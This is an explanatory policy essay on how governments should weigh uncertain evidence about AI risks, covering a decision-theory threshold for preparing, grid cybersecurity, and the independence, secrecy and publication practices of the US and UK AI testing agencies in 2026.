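Governments that act early may commit themselves to poor rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from Bengio and colleagues. A simple rule from decision theory helps show how much evidence is enough to act on.

Let $C$ be the cost of preparing needlessly and $L$ the net loss from being unprepared, meaning the damage that preparation would have prevented minus what it would have cost. If the probability of harm is $p$, an agency that prepares can expect to waste $(1-p)C$, and one that doesn't can expect to lose $pL$. Preparing is better when $pL > (1-p)C$, which gives

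$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If preparing costs $1 million and being unprepared would cost a net $50 million, the agency should prepare when the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%.

The rule also shows when the experts' disagreement matters. Suppose that AI better than any expert would have a 10% chance of causing some disaster if nobody prepared. Erdil's 20% forecast for such AI then implies a 2% chance of disaster, and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% implies 3.5–6.5%. The 10% is invented and the two forecasts cover slightly different periods, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

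| Net loss from being unprepared, if preparing costs 1 | Prepare if the probability is above | On Erdil's forecast | On the AI Futures Project's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | No | No |
| 20 | 4.8% | No | Depends on the forecaster |
| 50 | 2.0% | Yes, barely | Yes |
| 200 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |

An agency could therefore start with the measures in the bottom row, which everyone agrees on, and save the argument about dates for the measures in the middle.

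Critics can fairly object that both $C$ and $L$ are guesses. An official who wants to act can always imagine a worse disaster, and a large enough $L$ justifies preparing for almost anything. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials may also set $C$ too low, because hasty regulation can protect large companies from start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Publishing a range for each figure helps others see which assumption the decision depends on.

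False alarms also damage an agency's credibility. An agency that prepares for many separate dangers, each with a probability of 1/51, will prepare needlessly 50 times out of 51. If it issues a public warning each time, power companies will soon stop listening. If the credibility lost in each false alarm is worth another $4 million, $C$ becomes $5 million, and the probability that justifies acting rises from 2% to about 9%. Quiet preparations, such as training testers or agreeing on who calls whom, put little credibility at risk, so an agency can make them at much lower probabilities than a public warning would require.

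People can also mistake successful prevention for a false alarm. If software companies used Mythos Preview to fix their worst flaws before criminals had anything like it, the public would have seen a frightening announcement and then no disaster. This makes it hard to tell from the lack of a disaster in May 2026 whether the April warnings were excessive.

### What an agency can do now

Some preparations are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise, the ability to test models, systems for tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They propose basing security measures on what models have been shown to do, and labour policies on observed effects such as lost jobs. But governments would need to build retraining and unemployment insurance systems in advance, because they take years to set up.

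An agency should also write down its own forecasts and score them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Such a record would show an agency which of its forecasting methods tend to be too slow. Forecasts are more useful to a minister if they are conditional. For example, an agency could estimate the chance of a successful attack on the grid if power companies replace their old software and the chance if they don't, rather than give a single figure.

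The power company question depends little on when AGI arrives, because models can already carry out much of the attack. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep malicious actors from getting these abilities.

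The delay before open models catch up gives officials a usable warning. Mythos Preview completed the test "The Last Ones" in April, and Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights, completed it in July. When a closed model first passes a test like this, power companies may have only about three months before anyone can download a model that sometimes passes it. That is long enough to install security updates, restrict remote access and rehearse running the equipment by hand. But replacing control software can take years, so power companies have to start replacing it before any model passes the test.

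## Whether agencies' findings are independent and reach decision-makers

The testers who first see a model pass a test like "The Last Ones" usually can't order power companies to prepare, so an agency can know about a danger without the government acting on it.

The government can also act without publishing any findings. Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model in June 2026, citing security concerns. The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 "chaotic". Outsiders can't judge decisions like these without seeing the evidence for them.

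Suppose government testers find that a new model can break into a copy of a power company's network. The finding can still go to waste in several ways:

- The testers may not share it with the agency that advises power companies, perhaps because it is classified.
- The minister may not believe it, because the developer calls the risk low or because last year's warning came to nothing.
- Someone between the testers and the minister may alter it. "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts" could become "the model usually failed", which is true but misleading.
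- Officials may keep it from people who could check it, such as a researcher who would have noticed that the copied network had a hole no real company would leave open.

An agency close to the head of government may find it easier to get its findings shared and believed, but harder to stop someone from altering or withholding them. CAISSI moved much closer to the White House during 2026.

### CAISSI's leadership and publications in 2026

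In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the agency, then called CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. Also in April, the agency's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days of starting.

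A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

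On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, although CAISI was part of Lutnick's department. This fits The Information's account of who was running the agency. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News says Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd had raised the matter two months earlier.

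The pause had exceptions, including the July reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In late 2024, the agency and UK AISI had published joint tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The pause may therefore mainly affect reports about American models. Outsiders can still learn something about American models from the reports on Chinese ones, which include American scores for comparison.

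On 20 July the government confirmed that Chris Fall had resigned as director of the US AI safety agency after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman was named as his replacement (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*). In November the Associated Press reported that the agency still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was also its acting director. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to defend an unwelcome finding.

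In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources, two former officials, asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two reports may describe the same arrangement. A White House official gave The Information a reason for the move, so the basic fact seems fairly solid. An informal arrangement is worrying because it may leave no record of who asked for a change to a finding.

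The Pentagon's AI office has also become harder to follow since it changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's website now names only its two most senior officials. The Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven, its main AI system for command and intelligence.

### What closeness to the president might bring

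The White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. The government had such problems in the spring, when officials disagreed about who should lead the response to Claude Mythos Preview and CISA waited weeks for access to the model.

Supporters of the move also hope it will bring CAISSI prominence and perhaps money. Britain's experience partly supports them. UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister, and the government gave it £100 million at the start, many times CAISSI's annual budget. But the prime minister set up the taskforce because he was already interested in AI safety. Moving an existing agency closer to a president won't necessarily make the president interested in its work.

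CAISSI may also have moved close to the wrong officials. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI efforts. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its mandate is to keep America in the lead and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans".

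Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists the co-leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor of OPM. They report to President Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, and neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among them. A CAISSI finding might therefore have to pass from the testers to Kratsios or Cairncross, and then to the task force, before it reached the president, and someone at each step could soften it or leave it out.

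Clayton's appointment could help in one respect, because the director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and so could compare CAISSI's results with classified ones. But the task force has to promote American AI as well as protect Americans from it. A finding that an American model is too dangerous to release would bring those aims into conflict.

Critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry, though they don't describe a known case. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such interference because they would never have seen the original finding.

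### The case for secrecy

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order's secrecy but gives a good reason for some of it. If the government published its hacking benchmark, adversaries could work out which attacks it can and can't detect. A full record of a successful test could also serve as instructions for a real attack.

Companies also share more when it stays confidential. Anthropic let METR see far more than it allowed METR to publish. American testing is voluntary, so a developer that expected an agency to publish every bad result could withhold its next model from testing, and the agency might soon have much less to publish.

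### The case for publication

Outsiders can find errors in published results. For example, anyone can ask why GLM-5.2 got different ExploitBench scores in two CAISI reports, because both reports are public. If both were classified, only a few officials could notice the difference, and they might be the people who ran the tests.

Secrecy can also keep findings from the people who need them. Hickok points out that many cybersecurity staff at companies that run critical infrastructure won't know the results of the classified tests. A power company's security chief may therefore not know that the government has seen a model break into a network much like the company's. State officials who review AI companies' reports may not know the results either.

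Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but most of their aides lack the clearances to help them prepare. Members also can't question an agency about the results in a public hearing. According to Hickok, the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, which could check whether the testers applied their standard consistently.

Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems. This is less of a problem for Britain, whose intelligence agencies already exchange secrets with the NSA, than for Kenya, which belongs to the same international testing network as the United States but isn't one of its closest intelligence partners.

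Drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits all involve published criteria or records that outsiders can review, and Hickok wants something similar for AI. The comparison works only in part, because the details of an AI test, unlike those of a crash test, could help someone cause harm. Software security is a closer comparison. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish the details, which gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a deadline for doing so.

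### What agencies could publish without much harm

A test produces several kinds of information, and publishing some of them is much more dangerous than publishing others.

| Information | Main danger in publishing it | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with the number of attempts and the limits on each | Attackers learn which models are worth trying | Publish by the day of the model's release |
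| How the test works | Developers may train for it | Publish, with a few old tasks as examples |
| Questions still in use | They stop measuring anything | Keep secret, but let outside experts with clearances inspect them |
| Records of successful attacks | Criminals can copy them | Publish only a summary |
| Unrepaired flaws in other software | Criminals can use them at once | Tell the maker first and publish after the repair |
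| A company's training methods | Rivals can copy them | Keep confidential |

Keeping a model's scores secret protects very little once the model is available, because attackers can try it themselves. This is especially true of models with public weights, which may be why CAISI could continue to report on Chinese ones. If a developer never releases a model, the agency could publish its scores after a fixed period, unless they would reveal an unrepaired flaw.

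While Anthropic was still restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI published how often the model completed "The Last Ones". A power company could use that figure to decide how urgently to act, and an attacker without access to the model gained little from it. The figure might have encouraged someone to try to steal the model, but Anthropic's announcement had already made clear how valuable the model was.

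Agencies should set the rules for when to publish findings before they know the results. Otherwise an official can always find a reason to delay a particular report. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces in advance when it will publish unemployment figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner within hours of a weak jobs report, but the next month's report still came out on schedule.

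An AI testing agency can't set its publication dates a year ahead because it doesn't control when companies release models. But it could promise a report within, say, 30 days of each release, and require any official who wants a delay to sign a statement giving the reason and an end date. Officials could still suppress a report, but there would be a record of who was responsible.

### The NSA's double role and the unpublished framework

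The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for hacking ability and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA doesn't set the standard alone, since the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark. But the director makes the final decision about each model and, according to Budd's letter, decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

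Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model must solve 60 to count as a "covered frontier model", and a developer's new model solves 62. If the same office sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, it could raise the threshold to 65 after seeing the score, and nobody outside would know. An honest mistake is probably more likely than deliberate manipulation. If a fault in the test software makes every model look weaker than it is, the people who wrote the software may be the least likely to suspect it.

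The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Government agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources but considers the burden manageable.

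The proposal does more to protect the assessors from AI companies than from the NSA. The centres depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to embarrass an important customer. One of the Energy Department's national laboratories would be a little more independent of the NSA. It would also help if the NSA gave its threshold to GAO or the congressional intelligence committees before testing each model. They could then see whether the threshold had changed without repeating the test.

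The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get a model early. This part seems easy to accept, because a power company could then find out how to qualify, and a company the government rejected would have some grounds to complain.

The order also called for a framework explaining how companies take part in the voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service lists NIST, CAISI's parent organisation, among the agencies responsible for it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, according to a White House official, the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish it. Even companies such as OpenAI and Google had not seen the details before a White House briefing, and companies that were not invited could face a difficult choice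 about whether to join.

CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished in September. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists wrote that trusted-partner status still had no public criteria. The government has little reason to keep the whole framework secret. It could put the hacking thresholds in a classified annex and publish the rest, including who can apply, what companies must provide and how they can challenge a decision.

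### Dependence on AI companies

An agency free from political pressure may still be reluctant to annoy the companies it tests. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the crash tests of the US road safety agency, which publishes its results. That agency buys its cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't withhold next year's cars over a poor rating. CAISI can't buy unreleased AI models, so it needs developers' agreement to test them.

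The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicts that leading American companies will take part in voluntary testing, if only to avoid stricter rules later. That gives the government some influence over them, but only while stricter rules seem possible. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that Vice President Vance had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord companies signed that month sets out four layers of safety controls. President Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding". By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

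OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June, shortly before news of the publication pause. The company could have expected gentle treatment, or it could have wanted a competent tester. A respected result may save it from dealing with dozens of less competent testers, or protect it from a false alarm. A published finding that an American company disliked would be better evidence of independence than OpenAI's support.

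Political control can also hurt companies. The administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Hickok warns that the order lets the administration choose winners and losers. A politically convenient report could exaggerate the dangers of one company's model or hide the dangers of another's, so companies also have reason to want the methods published.

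A legal right to test models would make CAISI less dependent on companies, but it would also give more power to whoever controls CAISI. Congress would therefore be wise to combine any new right of access with a duty for CAISI to publish its findings.

### The bill on CAISSI and the British comparison

No law establishes CAISSI, so a future administration could close or rebuild it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the agency into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the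 agency may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Obernolte has also drafted a broader plan with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would give the agency a legal basis and also limit state AI laws, which is much more controversial.

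A law establishing CAISI would make it harder to abolish but not necessarily independent. The president could still appoint a compliant director, and the White House could still ask to see reports first. To guard against this, Congress could give the director a fixed term, set deadlines for publication and require the agency to tell Congress whenever someone delays a report. Congress would also have to keep funding the agency. The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, but Congress stopped funding it 31 years ago.

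UK AISI has no more legal independence than CAISI. It is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has not passed a law to protect it. In February 2025 ministers dropped bias in AI from its remit. It is also close to the prime minister, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became his AI adviser later that year.

UK AISI nevertheless publishes results from testing the hacking abilities of leading American models. Its larger budget helps, and British ministers have less reason than the White House to worry about embarrassing American companies. UK AISI could still lose the access that companies voluntarily give it if it published a harsh report, and ministers could stop publication at any time. For now, American legislators who want a detailed public report from a government on a new American model will probably have to rely on the UK's.
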